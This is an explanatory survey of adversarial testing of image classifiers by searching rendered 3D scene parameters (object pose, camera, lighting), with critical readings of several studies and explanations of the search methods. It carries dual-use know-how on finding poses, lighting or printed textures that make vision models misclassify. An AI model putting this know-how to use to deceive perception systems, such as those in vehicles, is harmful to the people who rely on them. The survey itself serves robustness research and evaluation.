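# Adversarial search over rendered 3D scenes, object poses and simulated conditions

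## Searching the scene instead of the pixels

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "school bus". The standard test of a classifier is to run it on a large set of photographs and count the mistakes. People mostly photograph buses upright and in daylight, though, so a good score doesn't show how the classifier handles a bus lying on its roof or half-hidden in fog. To test such cases, testers render a three-dimensional computer model of a bus under conditions they choose, and search for conditions that make the classifier fail. The same method works on object detectors, models that answer questions about pictures, and the software that steers cars and robot arms.

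Some notation helps. Call the classifier f. A renderer, R, is a program that turns a list of numbers into an image, and the numbers are the scene parameters, φ: where the object stands, which way it faces, where the camera is, how strong the light is. So R(φ) is a picture and f(R(φ)) is the label that the classifier gives it. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, a study of familiar objects in odd positions, use this notation and divide φ into the object's shape, its surface textures, the background, the camera and the lighting. If y is the true label and Φ is the set of scenes that the tester allows, the search is for

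φ in Φ such that f(R(φ)) ≠ y.

Many searches vary only the object's pose, which takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation (yaw, pitch and roll). When the scene unfolds over time, as in a driving simulator, a written requirement replaces the label, and engineers call the search falsification.

The better-known way to break a classifier starts from a photograph x that it gets right. The attacker looks for a change δ to the pixel values that solves

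maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The loss, L, grows as the classifier's output moves away from the true label. ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any pixel, and ε is the budget. The images within budget form a "norm ball" around x. With a small ε, the altered image typically looks identical to the original, but the classifier still mislabels it.

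A pixel attack on a 299 by 299 colour image can adjust each of its 268,203 numbers separately, but only by a little. A pose search adjusts six numbers, each of which changes many pixels at once, often by a lot. A pixel attack therefore can't turn the bus round, because that would change the pixels by more than any reasonable budget allows. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu (2018) objects to pixel budgets because the pixels of a natural photograph record light that has interacted with the geometry of a scene, whereas a pixel perturbation corresponds to nothing that happened in front of the camera. Liu proposes perturbing the lighting and geometry, which changes the pixels indirectly.

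Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, tested pixel and scene attacks on the same two classifiers, using 102 rendered images that the classifiers had labelled correctly and with high confidence. The scene attack could alter 14 numbers: five for lighting and three each for the object's rotation, position and colour. Both attacks had the same number of steps and were penalised for visible change. The pixel attack succeeded on 99 images against one classifier and on all 102 against the other, while the scene attack succeeded on 14 and 6. These low counts are weaker evidence of robustness than they appear, because the penalty limited the scene attack to small changes to a well-placed object, and real scene changes need not be subtle. In a separate experiment on 233 images, Zeng and colleagues tried to find scene parameters that would reproduce successful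 pixel attacks on one of the classifiers. Only 8 of the resulting images kept the wrong label. They acknowledge that their optimiser may have missed some solutions, but the two kinds of attack do seem to find largely different failures.

Papers on defences against pixel attacks often cited security as their motive. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) looked for a real system whose attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. The car has to cope with fallen signs anyway, since wind also blows them over. An attacker may not need to alter anything, and can instead submit ordinary pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues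 wanted researchers to start from what a plausible attacker can do, and they described the space of changes that preserve an image's content as largely unexplored. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) argued that good average performance can hide egregious worst-case errors, and that a model that resists one attack may fall to another. They proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image that human judges agreed was clearly a bird or clearly a bicycle. The model could decline to answer, but a single confident mistake counted as failure. Brown and colleagues chose this severe standard because they wanted models to be protected against accidents as well as attacks.

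### What can vary, and who sets it

*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks that use one family of renderers, sorts the attackable parts of a scene into geometry, texture, pose, illumination and sensors. Of the works it covers, 15 attack texture, 7 geometry, 5 pose, 2 illumination and 1 sensors. The parameters that don't change the object itself have therefore received the least attention, at least among attacks that use these renderers.

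Who the adversary would be is also least obvious for these parameters. A person could set some of them on purpose, but others depend only on the weather or the time of day.

| Scene parameter | What the numbers fix | Who could set it |
|---|---|---|
| Object pose | Position and orientation | An attacker, by parking a van askew or tipping over a sign; also wind and collisions |
| Viewpoint | Position and direction of the camera | Usually the owner of the camera; an attacker can get a similar effect by moving the object |
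| Lighting | Direction, strength and colour of each source | An attacker for lamps, nature for the sun |
| Weather | Density of rain, fog or snow | Nature, though an attacker can wait for a bad day |
| Background | What stands behind the object | An attacker in part, by choosing where to put the object |
| Layout | Which objects are present, and where | An attacker for a few of them, chance for the rest |

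Pose and viewpoint overlap. Turning a bus by 30° and moving the camera 30° around it produce the same outline. The images differ because turning the bus changes which side the sun hits, while moving the camera changes the street behind it.

How much a failure matters depends partly on who sets the parameter that causes it. An attacker who controls the parameter will choose the bad setting, however rarely it occurs naturally. If no attacker can control it, the failure matters according to how often the setting occurs naturally. Even a rare setting can occur often in a large deployment. A fleet of cars that processes millions of camera frames a day will encounter a one-in-a-million condition every day.

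### Where the true label comes from

We need to know the right answer to tell whether a classifier is wrong. For pixel attacks, we can infer it from the norm ball, the set of images within a tiny distance of the original image x. If x shows a cat, any image in the ball presumably shows the cat too. Gilmer and colleagues describe this as a way to propagate labels from images that people have labelled to their close neighbours. This method doesn't work for images farther from x, such as those produced by turning or relighting the object.

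In a scene search, the label comes from the 3D model the tester loads. If the model is a bus, the correct label for every render is "bus", whatever the yaw or weather, so a program can check millions of renders without anyone looking at them.

This works only while the image shows enough to identify the object. A bus far enough away is three yellow pixels, and one too close to the camera may fill the frame with a blank panel. A bicycle seen exactly end-on is a thin upright line with handlebars, which a person might well call something else. In each case the label is still true of the scene, but the image no longer supports it, so an error reveals little about the classifier. Alcorn and colleagues kept the centre of each object inside the camera's view, which does not guarantee that the rest of it fits. They hold that an odd pose of a known object ought to get the correct label, yet they also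 call classifying an arbitrary pose an "ill-posed" task. Both positions seem partly right, and where one gives way to the other depends on which poses the tester allows.

The label can also become wrong if the search changes the property that the question depends on. Zeng and colleagues attacked a model that answers questions about simple rendered objects, and found that the search often succeeded mainly by changing the colour of the object being asked about. If the question is about a red cube and the cube is no longer red, an answer counted as an error may be correct. The researchers inspected the results and concluded that the original answers were still valid because their method penalised visible changes. That conclusion would have been harder to defend with a looser penalty.

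A tester can remedy this either by narrowing Φ in advance, for example by requiring the whole object to be in frame and above a certain size, or by asking people to judge the images. Brown and colleagues proposed asking people about every submitted image and requiring them to agree unanimously. People are too slow to judge every image during a search that renders thousands, so it is more practical to have them check the failures afterwards.

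### Average-case and worst-case failure

Suppose a tester can vary only the yaw of a bus, and the classifier is right at every angle except within one 4° stretch. If the tester renders the bus at random angles, about 1% of the pictures will fool the classifier (4/360, or 1.1%), which is the average-case failure rate. A tester who wants to know whether any angle fools the classifier can render the bus every 3°, which takes 120 pictures and is certain to hit the stretch. A hundred random renders would have about a one-in-three chance of missing it. If every object in a test set has its own bad 4°, the classifier scores about 99% on random views but 0% when the tester searches for a bad view of each object.

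Average-case failure is the probability that f(R(φ)) ≠ y when φ is drawn from a distribution D. Worst-case failure occurs if f(R(φ)) ≠ y for at least one φ in Φ. The average-case rate depends heavily on D. Testers often sample all angles with equal probability because it is simple, but buses on real roads are almost never upside down, so a failure rate over uniform poses does not predict the failure rate in traffic. The worst case requires no distribution, but it depends on how broadly the tester defines Φ, and a broad enough Φ will contain scenes that nobody could label.

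The exhaustive method in the example quickly becomes impractical as more parameters are added. The same 3° step over yaw, pitch and roll requires 1.7 million pictures, and ten settings for each of the three position numbers bring that to 1.7 billion. Searches over realistic scenes therefore have to be selective. If a selective search finds no failures, that does not prove there are none, because a better search might have found some. The same problem has arisen in research on pixel attacks, where Gilmer and colleagues count 18 proposed defences that later attacks showed to be weaker than first reported.

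The gap between average and worst case also appears in real classifiers, if less starkly than in the invented example. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, measured it for flat images, which they rotated by up to 30° and shifted by up to about a tenth of the image's width or height. The transformation moves the pixel at (u, v), counted from the image's centre, to

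u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

With only three numbers (θ, δu, δv) to search, it was feasible to test a grid of 31 angles and 5 shifts in each direction, or 775 versions of every picture. A standard classifier for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was right on 76% of unaltered images and on 63% after one random rotation and shift. It was right on every version in the grid for only 31% of images. Taking the worst of just ten random tries per image lowered accuracy to 48%. Following the gradient of the loss lowered it only to 63%, because the loss has many small local peaks where such a search gets stuck.

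Engstrom and colleagues ruled out cropping as the explanation by adding a black border to the images, so that nothing fell off the edge, and training a classifier on the bordered images. The grid search still lowered its accuracy from 74% to 15%. Robustness to pixel attacks did not carry over to the grid search. On handwritten digits, a network trained to withstand pixel attacks fell to 1% accuracy, while an ordinary network kept 26%.

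A rotated photograph still shows the object from the same viewpoint, as if the camera had been rolled about its line of sight. Showing another side of the object, such as the underside of a bus, requires a 3D model or at least another photograph.

### Painting the object

One other line of work uses three-dimensional models and a renderer and is easy to confuse with scene search. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, left the shape of an object alone and computed a deceptive texture for its surface. A pattern that fools a classifier from one angle tends to stop working when the camera moves, so they optimised for many views at once. At each step their method drew fresh poses, distances and lighting at random, rendered the object, and adjusted the texture x′ to increase

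E[log P(target | t(x′))] − λ E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here t is a randomly drawn rendering, P is the probability that the classifier gives to a wrong label chosen beforehand, and E is the average over renderings. The second term, with weight λ, penalises visible difference from the original texture x. They then had a turtle 3D-printed in the resulting colours and photographed it 100 times from various viewpoints. The classifier labelled it a rifle in 82 of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it a turtle in 2. A baseball with "espresso" as its target was labelled espresso in 59 of 100 photographs. The classifier correctly labelled printed copies with their normal colours.

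Athalye and colleagues averaged over sampled poses to find one texture that fools the classifier from nearly every pose. A pose search instead leaves the texture unchanged and varies the pose until the classifier fails. The deceptive turtle also requires someone to design it, print it and leave it where a camera will see it, while an ordinary object can end up in a bad pose by falling over.

Their simulations include a small test of pose and lighting alone. Before any repainting, the classifier correctly labeled 68.8% of random renderings of the ten 3D models, compared with 78.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The 68.8% is an average over random poses and lighting, with no search for the worst pose.

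## Searching object poses with an ordinary graphics renderer

Alcorn and colleagues say they were the first to search for poses at which well-known classifiers fail on familiar objects. They posted the study in 2018 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in 2019. Their main result is that the classifier got 97% of the sampled poses wrong, but this figure depends heavily on which poses they sampled.

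The classifier was Inception-v3, a Google network that labels 77.45% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The researchers bought about 100 3D models and kept 30, each from a different ImageNet category that might turn up in or near traffic, such as a school bus, a park bench or a German shepherd. They kept a model only if it looked realistic and Inception-v3 recognised it in ordinary views. They checked recognition with 36 upright renders per object, one for every 30° of yaw at each of three distances. The classifier got 83.2% of these right, so artificial-looking renders alone can't explain its later failures. All the main tests used a plain grey background, because a classifier can often guess an object from its surroundings.

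A 3D model is a mesh of triangles, and a pose change moves every corner v of every triangle to

v′ = R_yaw R_pitch R_roll v + T.

The three R's are rotation matrices, one for each angle, and T = (x, y, z) is a shift. The angles could take any value. Depth, z, could vary over a range of 28 units, and x and y could take any value that kept the object's centre inside the frame. The object's shape, its textures and the camera stayed fixed.

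### Three ways to search

The simplest method is random search, which draws all six numbers uniformly from their ranges, renders the object, records the label and repeats. Alcorn and colleagues did this a million times per object under each of three lighting strengths, for a total of 90 million renders. Inception-v3 correctly classified 3.09% of the median object's renders. Together, the 30 objects received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels, and a typical object received 240 different wrong labels with a confidence of at least 0.7.

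When almost every random pose fails, a search for any failure at all ends within a draw or two, so it can't show which search method is better. The researchers therefore set a harder task, which was to make the classifier give one particular wrong label, t. Writing w for the six pose numbers and f_t for the probability that the classifier gives to label t, they looked for

w* = argmax f_t(R(w; φ)),

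with the rest of the scene, φ, held fixed. In practice they minimised the loss L = −log f_t, which is smallest when f_t is largest.

Their first method refined random search. Because the object's size in the image strongly affects the label, and depth controls the size, they began by drawing 10 random poses at each of 30 evenly spaced depths. They recorded the highest probability of t at each depth, then continued drawing random poses between the two best depths.

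The second method, finite differences, follows the slope of the loss. An ordinary renderer can't report that slope, but a tester can estimate it by nudging one parameter up and down and rendering both versions:

∂L/∂w_i ≈ [L(w_i + h/2) − L(w_i − h/2)] / h.

Doing this for each parameter gives an estimated gradient, ∇L, and the search then takes a small step downhill, w ← w − γ∇L. Alcorn and colleagues set both h and γ to 0.001 and took 100 steps. They replaced each angle θ with the pair (cos θ, sin θ) so that 0° and 360° count as the same orientation, which increased the number of parameters from six to nine.

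For the third method they used a differentiable renderer, which computes the slope itself and so needs no nudging.

For each object, they ran all three methods on the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often, with 50 trials per label. Every trial started from the best of 300 poses drawn by the depth-by-depth procedure, and each method then had 100 steps.

| Method | Median share of trials that hit the target label | Median top probability of the target | Renders for the start | Renders for 100 steps |
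|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-constrained random search | 78% | 0.29 | 300 | 100 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 | 300 | 1,800 |
| Differentiable renderer | 32% | 0.22 | 300 | 100, each with a gradient calculation |

The two columns of render counts are calculated from the described procedure. Finite differences needs two renders for each of the nine parameters, which makes 18 renders a step, or 19 with the one that checks the new pose. Both methods took the same number of steps, but finite differences used at least 18 times as many renders as random search once the trials were under way, and about five times as many overall.

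With the same number of renders, random search might well have had a higher hit rate than finite differences. If each of its 100 draws had the same chance p of hitting the target, then 1 − (1 − p)^100 = 0.78, so p is about 1.5% and about 170 draws would give a hit rate of 92%. If the 78% also includes hits among the 300 starting renders, the same reasoning gives about 670 renders in total. Finite differences used more than 2,000. This estimate is rough because it treats the median label as typical and ignores differences between trials, both of which would raise the number of draws needed. Finite differences may also be better for reaching high confidence, since following the slope can lead to a maximum that random draws only land near. But the table doesn't show that gradients justify the extra renders in a space of six numbers.

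The poor result for the differentiable renderer is harder to interpret. Alcorn and colleagues found its gradients noisy, since the renderer only approximates how pixels change as an object moves. They also warn that the 32% isn't directly comparable with the other figures, because the lighting and mesh fineness only roughly matched between the two renderers. They had tried to improve this method's results by letting it adjust a chain of 50 rotations instead of one. It was probably also the slowest of the three methods, as the ordinary renderer ran several orders of magnitude faster.

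### What lies behind the 97%

The 3.09% is a median over 30 objects whose recognition rates vary widely. Inception-v3 recognised the jeep in 0.29% of random poses and the umbrella in 49.88%. The mean is 7.1%.

In a large part of the sampled space, the object is far from the camera. For the differentiable renderer, the researchers placed the camera 2 to 30 units from the object's centre, and the depth range for the ordinary renderer was equally long. If the ordinary renderer's camera was in the corresponding place, almost 80% of the random poses were farther away than 8 units, the greatest distance in the check on ordinary views. An object that fills the height of a 299-pixel image at 4 units is about 40 pixels tall at 30 units. At 2 units it would be twice as tall as the frame, and at any depth it could be partly cut off. Most of the poses that the classifier got right were close to the camera.

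Many of the errors were also low-confidence predictions. The typical probability assigned to a wrong label was 0.21, compared with 0.41 for a correct one. A system that ignored low-confidence predictions would avoid many of these errors, but it would still fail to identify the object.

Distance and cropping don't explain all the errors. Errors with a confidence of 0.7 or more were spread almost evenly over every pose parameter, including depth, so the classifier also made confident mistakes at close range. In another test, the researchers kept the object centred and near the camera at a yaw of 45°, and varied only pitch and roll. They report that 83% of sampled poses, apparently from this test, caused the classifier to mislabel all 15 four-wheeled vehicles they tried.

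Alcorn and colleagues also repeated the random search with five balls, which look much the same from any angle. The error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, and many of the wrong labels for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball". If distance and cropping were enough to produce a 97% error rate, the error rates for the soccer balls should have been high too. Their bold pattern may make soccer balls unusually easy to recognise when small, though the researchers leave open whether the pattern or the variety of the training photographs explains the low error rates. Even so, these results make rotation the most likely cause of much of the failure on vehicles.

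It is less clear how many of these failures reflect a weakness in the classifier. The researchers, who consider labelling arbitrary poses ill-posed, didn't measure how often people could name the objects in the random renders. The 97% is therefore best read as the failure rate under uniform sampling over a very wide range, not as the failure rate in traffic. The results still show that Inception-v3 recognised these objects reliably when they stood upright at a moderate distance, and failed to recognise most of the vehicles when they were tipped over, even with the object large and centred.

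### How small a change is enough

To find out how close the failures lie to the successes, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified poses per object. They then resampled one parameter at a time, 100 times each, holding the other five fixed.

| Parameter redrawn | Median failure rate | Smallest change that caused an error (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
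| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

The classifier was right on 83.2% of upright renders spread over the full circle of yaw, so the sensitivity test doesn't show that a bus standing normally on the road becomes unrecognisable if it turns by 10°. The test's starting poses came from the random search, so many of them were odd poses that the classifier happened to get right. Where correct poses are rare and lie in small clusters, most of them are near the edge of a cluster. However, the test could also have missed failures closer to the starting poses, since 100 random angles around a circle are 3.6° apart on average.

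Experiments on flat images show a similar sensitivity to position. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, applied the same one-pixel change to every picture, without any search, and found that it fooled modern networks 30% of the time. *Lost in Translation* (2024) shows that tiny, realistic shifts can still change the outputs of DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two later and much larger networks that many newer systems use as components.

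### Whether a bad pose for one model is bad for another

An attacker without access to a particular model may be able to search for failures on a different one, if those failures carry over. For each object, Alcorn and colleagues collected 1,350 poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9, and tested two other ImageNet classifiers on the images. AlexNet, an older and weaker network, misclassified a median of 99.9% of them, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%.

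These figures are much less impressive next to the base rate. In a separate experiment on the same 30 objects, AlexNet misclassified 99.67% of random poses, so choosing poses that had fooled Inception-v3 made almost no difference. The researchers give no such base rate for ResNet-50. The shared wrong labels are more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 on 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so on 27.7%. With 999 wrong labels available, that is far more agreement than random guessing would produce, although some of it may come from labels that both networks tend to give to any strange shape on a grey background.

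A more useful comparison comes from the test on YOLOv3, an object detector, which finds objects in an image and draws boxes around them. Its developer trained it on MS COCO, a different collection with only 80 categories. The researchers used the 13 objects that both sets of categories cover and that YOLOv3 handled well in ordinary views. It failed on 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, but on only 19% of the poses that Inception-v3 got right with high confidence, so the two models tend to fail on the same poses. YOLOv3's failure rate varied widely between objects. It was right on 4 of the 1,350 school bus poses that Inception-v3 got wrong, and on 943 for the jeans, where detecting a "person" counted as correct.

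The YOLOv3 result also shows that confusion between similar vehicles can't be the main reason for errors like Inception-v3's. YOLOv3 only had to label a police van a "car", as it did in every ordinary view, but it succeeded on just 4% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3. Nearly any strange pose works, so an attacker has little need to search against a substitute model.

Alcorn and colleagues also looked for the same failures in photographs. They collected 150 pictures from the internet that Inception-v3 had misclassified and posed their 3D models to match. When the photograph showed an unusual pose, the classifier misclassified 98.3% of the matching renders. This result adds little, because the classifier gets about the same share of random renders wrong. When the photograph looked ordinary, it got about 45% of the renders right, which suggests that something other than the pose had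 often caused the original error. Their videos are simpler and give more convincing evidence that these poses exist outside the renderer. They filmed a phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella, all of which the classifier recognised in their usual poses, and found frames from strange angles that it misclassified. With only four hand-picked objects, though, we can't estimate how common such poses are.

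### Failures among views the network has trained on

Alcorn and colleagues considered two possible explanations. People photograph things from a few favoured angles, so the training images may lack other poses, or the networks may be fragile even near the poses in their training data. As evidence for the first, they compared a selection of bad poses with all of the roughly 1,300 training photographs in the object's category and found nothing similar.

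Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (first circulated as *Small in-distribution changes in 3D perspective and lighting fool both CNNs and Transformers*), separated the two explanations by controlling the training images. They rendered about half a million images of objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models, with 1,000 images of each object. For every image they drew the camera settings at random from fixed ranges. The camera could be anywhere around the object, 0.5 to 8 units away and any way up. One to four lamps of random position, size and colour lit the scene. All the objects had the same plain material, so colour and texture gave no clue to the category. The training images had no canonical pose that a network could learn to favour. The test images came from the same ranges, so any failure on them is within the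 training distribution.

To find failures near a correctly classified image, the researchers used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a standard black-box search method. It samples candidate settings from a distribution with a centre m, an overall step size σ and a covariance matrix C, which describes how far the distribution extends in each direction. Their version, CMA-Search, varies ten camera numbers: three each for the camera's position, the point it looks at and its upward direction, and one for its field of view.

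1. Draw λ candidates around the centre, x_j = m + σz_j, where z_j is random with covariance C.
2. Render each candidate and classify it. If the network gets one wrong, stop.
3. Otherwise, rank the candidates by the probability that the network gives to the true label, lowest first.
4. Move m to a weighted average of the best candidates, and reshape C so that the next cloud extends further in the directions in which they lay.

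Suppose the network becomes less sure when the camera moves left and down together, but not when it does either alone. The best candidates will then lie along that diagonal, and after a few rounds the cloud will be long and thin in the same direction. In simplified form, the reshaping is

C ← (1 − c)C + c Σ w_i y_i y_iᵀ,

where y_i is the step from the old centre to the i-th best candidate, divided by σ, w_i is its weight, and c controls how quickly the method forgets older rounds. The step size needs its own rule, because this update changes the overall scale too slowly, as Hansen (2016) explains in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, a tutorial. The method adds up the recent movements of the centre. If they point the same way, σ grows, and if they cancel out, σ shrinks.

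CMA-ES uses only the ranking of the candidates, so a jagged loss disrupts it less than methods that estimate gradients. Madan and colleagues found that gradient descent through a differentiable renderer worked poorly in their scenes. CMA-ES also needs few renders. They stopped each search after 15 rounds, so a search took at most 150 renders if they kept the usual population of ten candidates for ten parameters. Central differences would need 20 renders for each step.

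The search started from images that a ResNet18 network had classified correctly. Changing the camera produced an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of only 1.83% in its position. Changing the lights produced an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.52%. An earlier draft gave the lighting error rate as 33%. Each rate is an average over ten batches of 20 images, so sampling alone could shift it by six or seven points either way. The journal version, *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search* (Madan, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025), also reports 71% and 42%.

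The small size of the changes matters more here than the failure rates. The ResNet was right on only 75% of fresh test images, so ten random draws from the full ranges would include at least one failure 94% of the time. Finding a failure somewhere in the range is therefore easy, but finding one so close to a success is more surprising. The small changes also leave much less doubt about whether the label is correct than Alcorn's random poses do, because an object that is recognisable in the first image will nearly always be recognisable after the camera has moved by 2%.

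Madan and colleagues also tested two networks designed to keep their output stable when the image shifts sideways or up and down, to see whether this would help. A search over these shifts found no error for almost 95% of images, but both networks remained highly vulnerable to small changes in perspective and lighting. Moving a camera through space changes which surfaces are visible and how they overlap, and a network designed to handle shifts within the image has no built-in protection against that.

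Transformers, a newer type of network than the convolutional ones (CNNs) described so far, did worse. The search found an error for about 85% of the images they had classified correctly. But the transformers were right on only 58% to 64% of ordinary test images, against 75% to 82% for the CNNs, so they had probably learned this task less well. On *OOD-CV-v2* (2023), a benchmark of real photographs with unusual poses, shapes, textures, surroundings or weather, the two types of network lost about the same amount of accuracy, which doesn't suggest that transformers are weaker in general.

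Madan and colleagues favour a geometric explanation for why a network trained on the whole range still fails so close to images it gets right. In data with many dimensions, most points lie near a boundary between categories, so a network that places the boundary slightly wrong will have errors close to most of its correct answers. They tested this on artificial data, where two categories filled separate regions of a space with 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. Networks with over 99% accuracy still had errors near practically every correct point until the training set became very large. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions raised the amount of data needed almost a hundredfold, and with 500 dimensions 10 million examples weren't enough. The errors lay in solid regions next to the true boundary, as the theory predicts.

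It is less certain that the same thing happens with the rendered objects, because the networks made mistakes on 18% to 42% of ordinary test images, more than a slightly misplaced boundary would suggest. Nobody can draw the true boundary between pictures of cars and pictures of planes to check. The researchers also extended the search to ImageNet photographs, using a program that redraws a single photograph from a slightly different camera position. They found small camera movements that fooled both a ResNet18 and CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. They discarded blurry results but acknowledge that they can't be sure the redrawn views belong to the training distribution.

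Biased photographs are still a plausible reason why a classifier fails on most unusual poses, but they can't explain why a network trained evenly on all views still fails when the camera moves by 2%. Madan's convolutional networks were right on 70% to 74% of random views, even for 3D models they had never trained on, while Inception-v3, trained on ordinary photographs, was right on 3% of Alcorn's random poses. The two tasks differ in their categories and ranges, so the size of the gap means little, but training on every angle probably accounts for some of it.

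## Computing gradients through the renderer

Estimating a gradient by nudging each parameter takes two renders per parameter at every step. That is practical for the six numbers of a pose, but a mesh with 10,000 movable corners, each with three coordinates, would need 60,000 renders. A differentiable renderer can compute the effect of every parameter in one backward pass through its calculations. This has worked badly for poses so far. In the study by Alcorn and colleagues, such a renderer hit the target label in only 32% of trials. It works better for lighting and fine surface detail, largely because of how renderers compute pixel colour.

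### What happens when an edge crosses a pixel

Most real-time graphics programs use rasterisation. They project each triangle of a 3D model onto the grid of pixels, find the triangle that covers the centre of each pixel, and give the pixel that triangle's colour.

In a simple example, a pixel is one unit wide, with its centre at 0.5. A bus of brightness 0.9 covers everything to the left of an edge at position e, and a road of brightness 0.1 covers everything to the right. If e = 0.4, the centre falls on the road, so the pixel's brightness, I, is 0.1. Moving the edge to 0.41 or 0.45 doesn't change I, but moving it just past 0.5 makes I jump to 0.9. The slope ∂I/∂e is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it doesn't exist, so it can't guide a search. Nudging can still work, because a large enough nudge to a whole object moves its outline across the centres of at least a few pixels.

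Differentiable renderers can get a usable slope in several ways, one of which is interpolation. An interpolating renderer leaves the rendered image unchanged and approximates the slope afterwards. If an edge must move 0.1 to change a pixel by 0.8, the renderer returns the slope of the straight line between the two states, 0.8/0.1 = 8.

A soft renderer replaces the yes-or-no test at the pixel's centre with a gradual one, such as

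I = 0.1 + 0.8 σ((e − 0.5)/s), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

The number s sets how gradual the change is. A large s lets a pixel respond to edges farther away, but it also blurs the image.

Edge sampling relies on the fact that a camera's pixel collects light over its whole area. If a bus of brightness 0.9 covers 40% of the pixel and road of brightness 0.1 covers the rest, the pixel's brightness should be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42. Moving the edge to the right replaces road with bus, so the brightness rises at a rate of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per pixel width. A ray tracer, which follows individual rays of light, usually estimates the average brightness from random points inside the pixel. The colour at each point stays constant until the edge passes it, so differentiating those samples gives zero. An edge-sampling renderer adds samples on the edge and multiplies the difference in brightness across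 it by the speed at which it moves.

| Renderer | Brightness at e = 0.4 | Slope ∂I/∂e |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rasteriser | 0.10 | 0 |
| Interpolating | 0.10 | 8 |
| Soft, with s = 0.1 | 0.32 | 1.57 |
| Edge sampling | 0.42 | 0.8 |

The three differentiable renderers give slopes with the same direction but a tenfold difference in size. A constant factor would be harmless because the tester chooses the step size, but with interpolation, at least in this simple form, the factor depends on where the edge lies. At e = 0.49 the slope would be 80. A few such pixels can dominate the sum over the whole image and move the search in the wrong direction.

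### From the loss back to the scene

The chain rule links the classifier's loss to a scene parameter φ_i:

∂L/∂φ_i = Σ_p (∂L/∂I_p)(∂I_p/∂φ_i).

The sum runs over all pixels p. The first factor comes from the classifier and is the same one that a pixel attack uses. The second comes from the renderer.

Suppose brightening the example pixel raises the classifier's confidence that the image shows a bus, with ∂L/∂I = −0.5. With the edge-sampling slope ∂I/∂e = 0.8, ∂L/∂e = −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4. If yaw moves the edge to the right by two units per degree, this pixel contributes −0.8 per degree to ∂L/∂φ, the slope for yaw. The search sums these contributions over the pixels and updates the yaw by φ ← φ + γ ∂L/∂φ to raise the loss. With an ordinary rasteriser, ∂I/∂e is zero at every pixel, so the sum is zero however sensitive the classifier is.

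Almost any gradient attack on pixels can therefore become an attack on scene parameters. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) gives the general method of replacing the change in pixels with a change in parameters and multiplying each gradient by the renderer's derivative.

### Lighting as a short list of numbers

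The brightness of a surface changes smoothly with the light that falls on it, except at edges. Liu built a renderer that relies on this smoothness and ignores the edges. The renderer assumes matte surfaces, distant light sources and light that bounces only once, so objects cast no shadows on each other.

The renderer describes light with spherical harmonics, a fixed set of patterns over all the directions that light can come from. The simplest pattern is equal light from everywhere. The next three get brighter towards one side, and later ones add finer detail. Any lighting is a weighted sum of these patterns, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. If U_k is the weight of pattern Y_k, a point that reflects a share ρ of the light and faces in direction n has brightness

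I = ρ Σ_k U_k c_k Y_k(n),

where the c_k are known constants. The slope is then

∂I/∂U_k = ρ c_k Y_k(n).

It does not contain U, so the slope is exact and is the same under any lighting. Any ruggedness in the search must come from the classifier.

Liu used 49 patterns for each of three colour channels, or 147 numbers. The search is effectively smaller because a matte surface averages out fine detail in the light, and the formulas give a constant of exactly zero for 18 of the 49 patterns. Earlier graphics research that Liu cites found that the coarsest few patterns reproduce a matte object's appearance to within about 1%. This rules out bizarre lighting such as a checkerboard of tiny lamps. But the update rule lets the weighted sum go negative in some direction, which no real lamp could produce.

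The search started from lighting measured in a real place and made a ResNet-101 classifier mistake a t-shirt for a miniskirt. The classifier's confidence in "t-shirt" fell from 86% to 21%, below its 28% confidence in "miniskirt". Liu also limited the search to daylight, described by cloudiness and two angles for the sun. The search still found failures, but with more difficulty, which Liu attributes to having only three parameters.

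Liu uses the same renderer to attack an object's shape by moving the corners of its triangles, which tilts the triangles and changes their shading. Liu first subdivided the meshes to have more than 10,000 corners, to give the attack more freedom. The gradient leaves out changes in what is visible, so it would still be zero for the edge in the one-pixel example. This shortcut is reasonable for tiny dents in a surface but not for rotating a bus, and Liu leaves adversarial poses to future work.

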